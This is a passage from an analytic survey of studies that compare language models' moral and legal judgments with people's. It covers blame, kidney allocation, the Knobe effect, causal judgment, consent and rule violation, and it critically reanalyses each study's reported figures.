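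Tak and colleagues observed that when a prompt supplies the emotion, the model's written reasoning usually stays calm and uses the emotion as a premise: the model feels this, so it should choose that. Reasoning may therefore not make a model less open to irrelevant feelings, since it gives the model more room to work out what an angry person would decide. Its answer may then reflect what it has learned about angry people, and show little about how it judges blame when nobody has mentioned anger. Changing the activations is less open to this objection, because the written reasoning itself became emotional in tone.

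The cases also limit what we can learn about carelessness from the results. Tak and colleagues describe them as negligence scenarios, but their example is Dave, a used-car salesman who sells a car he knows has a hidden defect. The customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. Dave is dishonest, so a model can blame him without estimating any risk. The harm is also the same whether the model is "angry" or not. The experiment therefore shows that an induced emotion can change a model's judgment of blame, but it doesn't show that reading about a death has a similar effect.

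In a related test in the same study, models rated different wrongs for harm and for how much condemnation they deserved. The more harmful a model rated a wrong, the more condemnation it said the wrong deserved. Because the acts themselves differed, this link between harm and blame does not show how models judge two agents who do the same thing with different results.

### Responsible, but still in the draw

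Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked whether models let a judgment of responsibility affect what happens to a person. In their main story, two patients need a kidney, only one can have it, and a patient who goes without is likely to die within a year. Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, drug abuse, smoking or eating badly, and has either stopped or continued since the diagnosis. Patient A has no history of that behaviour.

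Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Seven ran both with and without reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration was run ten times on each version of the story. The human answers come from an experiment that Chan and colleagues published in 2024. Hosseini and colleagues had only its averages, spreads and sample sizes, and they describe such samples as mostly Western and educated.

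In the first experiment, Patient A has already received the kidney because of Patient B's behaviour. People and models rated Patient B's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Is Patient B responsible for ... | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not being selected? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

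The models with reasoning matched people almost exactly, while those without it were significantly more lenient about the organ failure and the lost transplant. Stopping the behaviour lowered people's ratings of responsibility for not being selected by 0.79 points and models' ratings by 0.89. It barely changed either group's ratings of responsibility for the behaviour itself.

In the second experiment, the participant can give the kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide randomly. Patient B has stopped drinking, smoking or taking drugs, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects as Patient A. People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time and Patient B 3.2%. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of their answers. Configurations with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, and those without it 24.7%.

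Two models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human split, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

### What the patient could have known

The second experiment also varied whether Patient B knew or could have known about the risk. In one version he knew, in another he didn't know but could easily have found out, and in a third he had no easy way of finding out. These versions roughly correspond to recklessness, negligence and no fault. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

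| Statement | People, all versions | Models, all versions | Models, patient knew | Models, patient had no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the basis of the behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Patient B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 5.38 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| It is Patient B's own fault if he doesn't get the kidney | 4.84 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

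In this second experiment, the models' average ratings were significantly lower than people's for responsibility too. This doesn't fit Hosseini and colleagues' summary that models largely agree with people about responsibility but don't act on that judgment. Much of the difference comes from the patients who could not have known. People's averages differed by no more than 0.61 points between versions on any of the four statements, while the models' responsibility ratings were 2.5 to 3 points lower for the patient who had no access to the information than for the one who knew.

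The summary is more accurate for the patient who knew. The models rated his responsibility for the behaviour and for the kidney failure about as high as people did, but they chose Patient A in only 24.2% of their answers. This fell to 7.5% when Patient B had no access to the information. The models' judgments and penalties therefore differ in a way that leniency towards uninformed patients cannot explain.

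The models made little distinction between a patient who knew the risk and one who could easily have found out, so their answers barely reflected the legal distinction between recklessness and negligence. They treated a patient who had been wrongly told that the behaviour was safe much like one with no access to the facts, and it made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI.

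### Why the models chose at random

The human ratings used in training may discourage anything that looks harsh or discriminatory. A model trained this way might avoid taking a kidney away from a smoker, however responsible it rates him. Hosseini and colleagues accept that training plausibly contributes but argue that it can't explain the whole pattern.

The researchers argue that the models weren't simply avoiding the choice. They reran the decision with five of the models and changed the name of the third option. The models picked it 79.3% of the time as "decide randomly", 73.5% as "flip a coin" and 77.8% as "leave it to chance", but 59.1% as "decline to choose". The drop suggests that the models picked the third option partly because it gave both patients an equal chance. But they still picked "decline to choose" most of the time, though it gave neither patient anything, so a tendency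 to avoid choosing probably plays some part.

They also looked at the reasons five configurations wrote down. In 279 answers, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose at random. A keyword search found that 97% of these answers both acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The models had evidently considered the behaviour. It is harder to know whether the stated reasons produced the choices, and two of the five configurations supplied an explanation written for the reader instead of their internal working.

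None of this is strong evidence against training as the cause, because a model that had learned from people's ratings to prefer equal treatment would also call the alternative unfair and give fairness as its reason. A better test would compare the same model before and after training on those ratings, but the study includes only finished models.

A general reluctance to treat people harshly is a less convincing explanation. Tak and colleagues' models recommended more severe punishment when the researchers induced anger, and most of the 2023 models punished the unlucky farm owner more. An earlier kidney study by Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce found that models rarely flipped a coin when the patients differed in age, dependants or general health. Models will evidently let a patient go without a kidney for some reasons, but they mostly refused when the only reason was that the patient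 was to blame for his illness.

The models showed the same resistance with other treatments. They chose Patient A 12% of the time when the patients needed a costly lung cancer drug and 23% of the time when they needed a hip replacement, compared with 16% for a kidney. In the hip replacement story, smoking doesn't cause the disease but makes wounds heal badly, which is a practical reason to prefer the non-smoker. But the increase for the hip replacement came from a few models and was not statistically significant.

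Reasoning did not bring the models' decisions closer to people's. In the seven models tested with and without reasoning, turning it on raised responsibility ratings on the five-point scale by 0.36 points for the organ failure and 0.56 for not being selected. Random choices also rose, from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable commitment to fairness that deepens with reasoning. But the rise in random choices came mainly from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose Patient A 1.7% of the time with reasoning, down from 32.8%, and GPT-5.4 mini 46.1%, down from 58.9%. The other five chose Patient A no more than 5% of the time in either mode, so their rates could hardly fall.

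The format of the experiment explains some of the preference for chance. In the main version, the models judged many variants of the story in one conversation. When the researchers put every question in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, and the models chose each patient more often. The people in the original experiment also judged several variants in one sitting, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Someone who asked a model about a single pair of patients would probably see a rate closer to 64%.

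## Intention, causation and consent: three judgments on which culpability depends

We usually judge how far someone is at fault for a harm by asking whether they intended it, whether they caused it and whether the person affected had consented. Purpose is the most culpable of the four states of mind in the Model Penal Code. A gunman who shoots to kill but misses is not guilty of murder, because he has not caused a death. A surgeon who cuts a patient open commits no assault if the patient has consented.

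People's views about right and wrong affect their judgments of intention and causation, even though these seem like questions to settle before blaming anyone. People's idea of valid consent also differs from the one that most philosophers and lawyers hold. All three judgments are therefore good tests for a model, because one that had learned only the textbook definitions would answer differently from people.

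### The chairman who did not care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe published the best-known example in 2003. A vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the vice-president says the programme will help the environment, the chairman is just as indifferent, and the environment benefits.

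Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had brought it about intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about the benefit. Yet in both versions he foresees the side effect but does not aim at it, so in the Code's terms he acts knowingly but not purposely. The answer should therefore be the same in both versions, whether or not "intentionally" covers foreseen side effects.

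Many philosophers and psychologists regard this Knobe effect as a bias, in which moral disapproval distorts people's use of a concept that has nothing to do with morality, but Knobe has argued that it isn't one. The dispute matters for fault because if jurors say that a defendant acted intentionally partly because they already disapprove of what he did, they can't then use his intention as an independent reason to blame him.

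Almeida and colleagues ran the story 100 times on each of four models. In each run, the model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and then answered yes or no to whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always gave the majority's answer, that he harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally. Llama 2 leaned the same way, but less strongly. It scored 0.39 on a measure of association from 0 to 1, and the other three scored 1.

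About a fifth of the people in each version disagreed with the majority, but the three models always gave the majority answer. Anyone using the models to estimate public opinion would conclude that nobody holds the minority view. In this respect, running a model a hundred times is more like asking one person with a firm opinion a hundred times than asking a hundred people.

The ratings of blame and praise were less uniform. People blame the harmful chairman much more readily than they praise the helpful one. All four models also gave more blame than praise, but the gap was much smaller for Claude 2.1, which rated praise for the helpful chairman at 3 out of 6 in every run. The other three models tended to give more blame and more praise than people did.

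GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, showed almost no difference between blame and praise. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), the study that named the correct-answer effect, it gave the harmful chairman the highest degree of blame in every run. It gave the helpful chairman the highest degree of praise in 516 out of 520 runs, even though he had said he didn't care about the benefit.

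### Before and after fine-tuning

The chairman story is so well known that the models' training data may include it, along with the human results. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) used 80 less familiar stories of the same kind, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill knows that a gadget will kill babies but doesn't care, and releases it to meet a deadline. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

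They tested each model before fine-tuning, when it had only learned to continue text, and after fine-tuning, which trains it further to give answers that people prefer. The table shows how much higher the average intention rating was for bad side effects than for good ones.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.24 | 1.60 |
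| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.39 | 6.07 |

People rated bad side effects 7.62 and good ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15, though these ratings come from an earlier experiment in which only 22 participants judged 20 of the 80 stories. Only the two larger Gemma models had a wider gap than people, although Raimondi and colleagues take their results as support for the view that models often amplify human biases. The largest Gemma model rated bad side effects 9.83 and good ones 3.76. The Llama and Mistral models had a gap about half as wide as people's. The gap grew with model size in Gemma but not in Llama.

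Raimondi and colleagues, who also traced the effect to particular layers of the networks, conclude that fine-tuning introduces it. Human writing presumably contains the same asymmetry, but they think only fine-tuning pushes a model towards consistent judgments. The pretrained models, which are built to continue text rather than answer questions, gave average ratings between about 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of story. But they may have been producing numbers with little regard to what Bill had done, in which case no gap would appear, whatever they had learned about intention. Asking them questions with obvious answers, in the same format, would help to settle this.

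### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The damage in Knobe's story is a side effect, since the chairman would make his profit even if the environment came to no harm. Other harms are means, as when somebody pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley so that his body stops it. Many philosophers think that a harm used as a means is worse than one merely foreseen. A harm used as a means is also easier to describe as intended.

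Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested whether people and models draw this distinction. They had GPT-4 fill in templates to produce 50 scenarios and tested ten, all with mild harms and mild benefits. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, but residents will temporarily lose the use of it, either as a means to the improvement or as a side effect. The researchers also varied whether residents would have lost the park anyway because of a city order, and whether Noor did the work herself or failed to stop a colleague, which made eight versions of each scenario. Each of 100 participants read 16 texts and rated whether the agent's conduct was permissible and whether the agent intended the bad outcome.

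People rated intention an estimated 0.19 higher when the harm was a means and 0.33 higher when it was avoidable. They rated permissibility lower in these cases, by 0.09 and 0.24. Whether Noor acted or failed to intervene made no clear difference to intention ratings, but people rated actions slightly more permissible than omissions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 also gave higher intention ratings and lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means or was avoidable.

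Both models' judgments matched people's less closely on intention than on permissibility. When asked about intention, they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating available. Yet earlier versions of GPT-4 and the same Claude 2.1 had said in every run that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The chairman announces that he doesn't care about the harm, whereas Noor means well and does little damage, and people too may hesitate to say that she *intended* the residents' disappointment.

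The results on means and side effects call for some caution because the stories used the phrase "as a means to", and a model could have reacted to those words without working out what the harm was for. GPT-4 also had trouble keeping the two kinds of harm apart when it wrote both at once, so Fränken and colleagues had to request them separately.

### Who set off the motion detector?

Icard and colleagues found in 2017 that people's judgments of causation depend on who was breaking a rule, although causation looks even more like a matter of fact than intention does. They also found that the effect reverses when the mechanism changes.

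In their story, a boss tells Suzy to be in a certain room at exactly nine o'clock and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at nine, and neither knows that the room has a motion detector that goes off if more than one person is there. Participants who read this version agree more strongly that Billy caused the detector to go off than participants who read a version in which he had permission to come.

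This mechanism is conjunctive, so the outcome needs both people. In the disjunctive version, the detector goes off if anybody is in the room, so either person would have been enough. Here people agree *less* that Billy caused the detector to go off when he was breaking the rule than when he had permission.

| The detector goes off if ... | If Billy had obeyed and stayed away | How breaking the rule affects Billy's rating as a cause |
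|---|---|---|
| more than one person is in the room | Suzy is alone and nothing happens | Raises it |
| anybody is in the room | Suzy is alone and it still goes off | Lowers it |

Icard and colleagues explain the reversal by the alternatives that people imagine. When someone breaks a rule, people most readily imagine that he had kept it, which in this case means that Billy stayed away. The detector that needs two people would then have stayed silent, so Billy's presence seems decisive, whereas the detector that needs only one would still have gone off, so his presence seems to have made no difference. If Billy had permission to be there, people have less reason to imagine him absent, and both effects are weaker.

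*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests a complementary reason, which is that people judge causes as if they were choosing what to tell a listener who must use the information to manipulate events in a simple game. It is more useful to mention the abnormal cause when the outcome needs both causes, and the normal cause when either is enough. But the derivation uses causes that are abnormal because they are rare rather than because they break a rule.

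On either explanation, the disjunctive story is more revealing, because someone who simply thinks badly of rule-breakers will call Billy more of a cause in both stories. To rate him as less of a cause in the disjunctive story, a person has to respond to how the detector works as well as to what Billy did wrong.

### GPT-4's high correlation

Almeida and colleagues used four such stories (the others involved a bridge, a computer and a battery), each in four versions, and asked for 100 runs per model. The table gives the correlation between each model's average answers and people's across the 16 story versions, and the effect of rule-breaking in the disjunctive versions as Cohen's d. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

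| Model | Correlation with people | Effect of rule-breaking when either person is enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 [0.28, 0.88] | 1.20 [0.58, 1.82] |
| Llama 2 | 0.40 [−0.12, 0.75] | −0.33 [−0.91, 0.26] |
| Gemini Pro | 0.24 [−0.29, 0.65] | 0.71 [0.08, 1.35] |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.01 [−0.50, 0.49] | −0.48 [−1.44, 0.19] |

In the conjunctive stories, all four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, as people do, though Claude 2.1's effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the disjunctive stories, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still raised the rule-breaker's rating, although GPT-4 raised it less than in the conjunctive stories, while Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 lowered it. The experiment was designed to detect this reversal, which appeared in the model with no correlation at all but not in GPT-4, the only model with a significant correlation.

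The intervals for Claude and Llama in the disjunctive stories both include zero, so neither model clearly lowered the rating. The data do support the claim that rule-breaking affected their answers differently in the two kinds of story.

An invented example shows how GPT-4 could score so well. Suppose people rate Billy 4 in both stories when he has permission. When he breaks the rule, they rate him 6 if the detector needs two people and 3 if it needs one. A model that gives the same ratings, except for a 5 in place of the 3, gets the direction wrong in the disjunctive story: it rates Billy higher for breaking the rule, while people rate him lower. Its correlation with people is still 0.62, mostly because it gets the 6 right. A model can also get both directions right and correlate poorly, if it rates Billy high in the stories where people rate everybody low. This may have happened with Claude,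 since half of the difference between any two of the 16 averages might come from the story rather than from rules.

GPT-4 also answered 4, the middle of the scale, in every run where nobody broke a rule. People's answers to the same stories varied widely. Perhaps GPT-4 treated the question of who caused the alarm as unanswerable unless somebody was at fault.

### Other collections of causal stories

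*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier and larger comparison of models with people. It used 144 stories about causation from 20 papers and 62 about moral permissibility from four. The researchers collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people and labelled the story "yes", "no" or, if the answers were divided about evenly, "ambiguous". The causal stories were split almost equally among the three labels, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4 did best, matching the label on 43% of these stories. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, matched 34%.

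Nie and colleagues then measured how each feature of a story affected the answers by comparing all the stories that had it with all those that didn't. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. Abnormality had an even larger effect on the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had the second-highest agreement with people on causation, at 41%. But people are more inclined to see a cause in events that break a rule, such as running in a corridor where that is forbidden, than in events that are merely unusual. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT had the opposite tendency, while GPT-4 and the first version of Claude were closer to people.

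This method analyzes each feature separately, so it can't detect the reversal in Billy's case. If abnormality raises the ratings in conjunctive stories and lowers them in disjunctive ones, averaging over all the stories mixes the two effects.

On MoCa's moral stories, no model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 did in Fränken and colleagues' study. MoCa used an earlier Claude and classic dilemmas in which people die, whereas Fränken and colleagues chose mild harms because severe ones can hide the effect of other factors.

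Causal judgment is still hard for newer models. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% of the causal questions correctly, again with "ambiguous" as a possible answer. It was right about 38 of the 48 stories labelled "yes", 25 of the 49 labelled "no" and only one of the 45 labelled "ambiguous". Without the ambiguous stories, its score would be 65%. It seems to have called things causes too readily and to have almost never recognised when people would disagree.

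*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) scored intention and causation separately on 187 older stories, counting the majority's yes-or-no answer as correct. All six models did better on intention. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 85% of the time on intention but only 55% on causation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 73% of the time on intention and 67% on causation. The average person agreed with the majority on about 70% of all the stories. That figure looks low because the majority's answer counts as correct whether 51% or all of the participants gave it, so almost half of them can be marked wrong on a story that divides people.

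A harder test has 1,093 causal questions, most of them based on older stories that GPT-4o rewrote in new settings. Seven ordinary models scored between 59% and 65%. Two models that reason at length before answering did worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57% and QwQ-32B scored 55%. Four people who tried 100 of the questions averaged 66%.

All nine models improved when Zhang and colleagues gave them a procedure to follow. The model identifies the events and decides whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, broke a norm or was intended. A fixed set of rules then turns these findings into a yes or a no. This raised DeepSeek-R1 to 70% and GPT-4 to 72%. When two events happen at once and either would have been enough, the rules select the one that bears more responsibility, given the norms and intentions involved. In the disjunctive detector story that would presumably be Billy's arrival,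 although people call him less of a cause when he breaks the rule. The procedure can therefore raise a model's overall score even if the model still gets this reversal wrong.

Longer reasoning has helped with a different causal task. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), people and models estimated probabilities from a description of a small causal system, and step-by-step reasoning raised the less human-like models to a rank correlation with people of about 0.85. But estimating a probability doesn't require choosing which of two people to name as the cause, and only that choice seems to depend on who was breaking a rule.

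### Agreeing without thinking it through

Consent affects whether someone is at fault because it can change what an act is. It distinguishes sex from rape, and a police search that a householder has allowed from an intrusion. Most philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists hold that consent counts only if it is given autonomously. It is less clear whether the person must actually think the decision through or only be able to.

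In 2022, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers gave participants stories about medical treatment, sex and letting the police in, and asked them to rate how far they agreed that the person in each story had given valid consent.

| The person who agrees ... | Average rating from people |
|---|---|
| thinks carefully and chooses what fits his own preferences | 5.98 |
| could do this but doesn't | 6.38 |
| is not capable of it | 4.78 |

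People's judgments of whether consent was valid depended heavily on whether the person had the capacity to reflect, but hardly at all on whether they used it. If anything, people rated a capable person's consent as slightly more valid when that person had not reflected. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found this difference significant, but it narrowly missed significance in Almeida and colleagues' reanalysis (p = 0.052). The safer conclusion is that people rate a capable person's unreflective consent as at least as valid as reflective consent.

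Almeida and colleagues requested 200 runs from each model. They dropped Claude 2.1, which gave no valid answers about sex, although some of their comparisons still mention it. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all rated consent as significantly less valid when a person who was able to reflect on the decision had not done so. GPT-4 still rated this consent as more valid than that of someone unable to reflect, while Llama 2's ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

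The models also differed in how readily they judged consent to be valid. GPT-4's average rating was 6.18, compared with 5.70 for people, and Almeida and colleagues suggest that it gave too much weight to the fact that the person had said yes. Llama 2's average was 2.22, which, taken at face value, implies that even a competent adult who has thought carefully doesn't give valid consent.

People's ratings of consent also varied by setting, from 5.23 in the police stories to 5.90 in the stories about sex. Gemini Pro reversed this order, with 4.66 for the police and 3.44 for sex, and GPT-4 also rated consent to the police highest. None of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with people's across the nine averages, although with so few averages even GPT-4's correlation of 0.58 could have arisen by chance.

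These ratings may not measure the same thing in models as in people. Each rating averages the answers to three questions about consent, which makes sense only if those answers are correlated. People's answers were reasonably consistent, with a reliability of 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4, 0.53 for Gemini Pro and 0.23 for Llama 2. A very low average from Llama 2 may therefore reflect a misreading of one of the questions more than a strict view of consent.

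The models' answers are closer than people's to the idea that valid consent requires actual reflection. This doesn't settle whether their answers are better, but it suggests that the models may have learned more about consent from what scholars write than from how ordinary people talk.

A later study, Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. Arbel repeated an experiment by Sommers on consent obtained by deception. In one case, a woman buys a car after the seller lies about its mileage. In another, a woman signs a bill of sale after the seller tells her it is a petition. The first lie is material, meaning that it concerns something that matters to the woman's decision, while the second concerns the nature of the transaction. People think a material lie undermines consent less than a lie about the nature of the transaction, even when they judge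 the material lie to have more impact on the person deceived. This conflicts with the textbook treatment, and the models Arbel tested showed the same pattern.

So models don't always agree with the scholars. Arbel's models may have resembled people more closely because they were newer, or because he asked about lies rather than reflection. Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others.

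## Rules with good and bad purposes, and acceptable exceptions

Moral views also affect how people decide whether somebody has broken a rule. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs and a blind man comes in with his guide dog. One person might say he didn't break the rule, because the owner only wanted to keep out animals that bother the customers. Another might say he broke it and was right to. Both would let him stay, but they disagree about what the rule forbids. Some experiments therefore ask whether a person broke a rule, and others ask whether it was acceptable to break it.

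### How much text and purpose count for people

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, gave the restaurant story to 272 volunteers. In the story, the owner banned dogs after one ran around, jumped and barked. Nearly all the volunteers (97%) said that a customer who brought in another badly behaved dog broke the rule. 48% said the same of a customer with a guide dog, and 7% of a customer with a goldfish.

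In a second study, 200 people judged stories about four rules, including the bans on shoes in the house and vehicles in the park. The estimated probability that a participant saw a violation was 62% when an act went against only the text, like wearing brand-new shoes indoors, and 22% when it went against only the purpose, like walking in with muddy feet. Hart's view predicts this order, and people with legal training showed it too. But purpose also clearly affected judgments independently of the text, which a pure textualist would not expect.

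These participants had also answered questions about whether the agent did what the text forbade and whether he caused the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Struchiner and colleagues suspected that such questions had changed the verdicts. In a later study, they asked only some of 364 participants whether the agent was morally blameworthy. The ratings below show, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly participants agreed that the agent broke the rule.

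| | Only the text broken | Only the purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

The rule's text carried greater weight only when people were also asked about blame. Adding that question raised ratings for the new shoes by more than a point but barely changed those for the muddy feet. Saying that a guest "broke the rule" can sound like an accusation, so people may be more willing to say that he technically broke it once they have said that he did nothing blameworthy.

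Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations, and the results fit either one. Perhaps people think of a rule as its text alone, and their reluctance to condemn an innocent guest interferes when they apply it. Or perhaps their idea of a rule includes both its text and its moral purpose, and the situation determines which counts for more. Most participants were Brazilian and answered in Portuguese, so people elsewhere may weigh text and purpose differently.

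### When the purpose is bad

All these rules had decent purposes, so anyone who defeated the purpose also did something undesirable. People who objected to the muddy feet might have been deferring to the host's wishes or simply disapproving of dirtying his floor. To separate these explanations, *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) used rules with the same text but either a good or a bad purpose.

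For example, a nuclear power plant restricts its control room to trained personnel. In the version with a good purpose, the managers want to prevent accidents, and a research assistant who has forgotten his training goes in. In the version with a bad purpose, they want to hide inhumane research on radiation exposure, and a human rights activist completes the training and goes in. Both people comply with the rule's text but defeat the managers' purpose. People who defer to the rule-maker should say that both broke the rule, but people guided by their own moral views should be more inclined to say that the assistant broke it than that the activist did.

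The other rules worked the same way. A king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. A family forbids its members to touch anyone outside the home, either to avoid a dangerous virus or to preserve its "racial purity". A parliament bans firearms near wild boar, either to protect an endangered population or to suppress an indigenous community's rite of passage.

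The participants were 127 students in an introductory law course at an Irish university. Each student read four stories, one for each rule, with either all good or all bad purposes. The table gives their average agreement that the agent had violated the rule.

| What the agent did | Good purpose | Bad purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Respected both text and purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Broke only the text | 4.55 | 4.55 |
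| Defeated only the purpose | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Both broke the text and defeated the purpose | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Defeating a rule's purpose raised the ratings by an average of 2.02 points when the purpose was good, but by only 0.35 when it was bad. The smaller increase could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a real effect of up to about three-quarters of a point. Violating a rule's text raised the ratings by about 2.6 points whether the purpose was good or bad, which is more than defeating even a good purpose did.

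The students therefore did not simply defer to what the rule-maker wanted. This fits Fuller's view that a rule's purpose is the moral goal it serves. It is harder to reconcile with a purposivism based on the rule-maker's actual intentions, because the managers intended to hide the research.

### Disapproval of the agent

At the end of the experiment, the students rated how far they agreed that each agent had done "a bad thing". These disapproval ratings correlated at 0.60 with the violation ratings. Flanagan and colleagues found that the morality of the purpose no longer helped to predict a student's verdict once they took the student's disapproval into account. Their mediation analysis suggests that people see defeating a good purpose as a violation because they disapprove of the person who does it.

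As with the ratings of probability in the flood story, it is uncertain which judgment influenced the other. The students rated disapproval after giving their verdicts, so the verdict may have influenced the disapproval. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, people judge the same behaviour to be more wrong when they learn that it was illegal. But this could not explain why the students' verdicts depended on the purpose. Flanagan and colleagues assigned the good and bad purposes at random, so we can be confident that the purpose affected the verdicts, even though it is uncertain whether it did so through disapproval.

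One study varied how blameworthy the agent was, while keeping the rule and its good purpose the same, to test whether blameworthiness affects judgments of rule violation. In one story about a ban on dogs in restaurants, the owner either cares for his dog properly or carries it in an uncomfortable carrier just after an operation. Cruelty to the dog has nothing to do with the ban. Yet among 168 students, when agents broke only the text of a rule, the average violation rating was 4.37 for blameworthy agents and 2.60 for less blameworthy ones. When agents defeated only the rule's purpose, the difference was small and not significant (3.49 compared with 3.14).

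The students may have called the cruel owner a rule-breaker because the survey gave them no other way to condemn him. A further experiment let 213 online participants rate his morality separately. The difference for agents who broke only the text was smaller (4.74 compared with 4.06) but still significant. The lack of a separate morality question may therefore explain some of the larger effect among the students, though the two experiments also differed in their participants and in how they measured violation.

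### The same rules with four models

Almeida, who worked on both human studies, also led the comparison with models. The team gave the power plant story and the other three to the four models from 2023. Each run covered all four stories, as in the original study, and included a record of the model's earlier answers. All 400 of GPT-4's ratings were usable. The researchers discarded 23 ratings from Llama 2, 33 from Gemini Pro and 147 from Claude 2.1.

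GPT-4's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the students' across 31 versions of the stories, compared with 0.65 for Claude 2.1, 0.62 for Gemini Pro and 0.59 for Llama 2. Like people, all four models gave the purpose significantly more weight when it was good than when it was bad. For GPT-4, the morality of the purpose made the most difference when the agent complied with the rule's text, as the research assistant and the activist did.

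The models' answers also varied almost as much as people's. The standard deviation for a single version of a story averaged 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for the students. In their other seven studies, Almeida and colleagues found clearly less variation in the models. They used the same temperature settings in all eight studies, so the correct-answer effect must depend on the question as well as on the model.

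The students and the four models still differed, mostly in how much weight they gave to the rule's text but also in how much they gave to its purpose. As in the flood story, a high correlation is possible despite these differences, here because some acts clearly complied with the rule and others clearly broke it.

### Does disapproval explain the models' verdicts?

Almeida and colleagues also repeated the analysis of disapproval, which can distinguish between models that give identical verdicts on the original stories. Suppose that two models both rate the forgetful research assistant 5 for violation and the activist 2. In the first model, the gap comes entirely from disapproval, so it would give both the same violation rating if it judged their acts equally bad. The second model would still give the assistant a higher rating.

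| | Does the purpose count for more when it is good? | Does this remain after taking disapproval into account? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | No |
| Gemini Pro | Yes | No |
| Llama 2 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 2.1 | Yes | Yes |

Llama 2 also differed from people in that, after the researchers took disapproval into account, whether the purpose was good or bad still had an overall effect on its ratings, regardless of whether the agent defeated that purpose. Only Gemini Pro showed the same pattern of significant results as the students, although its correlation with them was much lower than that of GPT-4, which had the highest.

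Almeida and colleagues take this as some evidence that GPT-4 reaches its verdicts differently from people. GPT-4's judgment of the act and the morality of the rule's purpose seem to affect its verdict independently. For instance, GPT-4 might have learned that people speak of violating the spirit of a good rule but seldom of a bad one, and might apply this pattern regardless of how it judges the agent.

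But the analysis is weak evidence about the process behind these judgments, because it relies on a single question about whether the agent did "a bad thing". If that question measures a model's disapproval poorly, perhaps because the model gives nearly the same number to acts that it otherwise treats differently, the unmeasured disapproval will look like a separate effect of the rule's purpose. The figures for variation don't rule this out, since they describe the ratings of violation. The remaining effect of purpose is significant in GPT-4 and not in people, but showing that the two effects differ in size would require comparing them directly.

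Gemini's match with human responses is no stronger as evidence, because its earlier verdicts were in its context when it rated the conduct. Those verdicts may have shaped its disapproval, as may have happened with the students.

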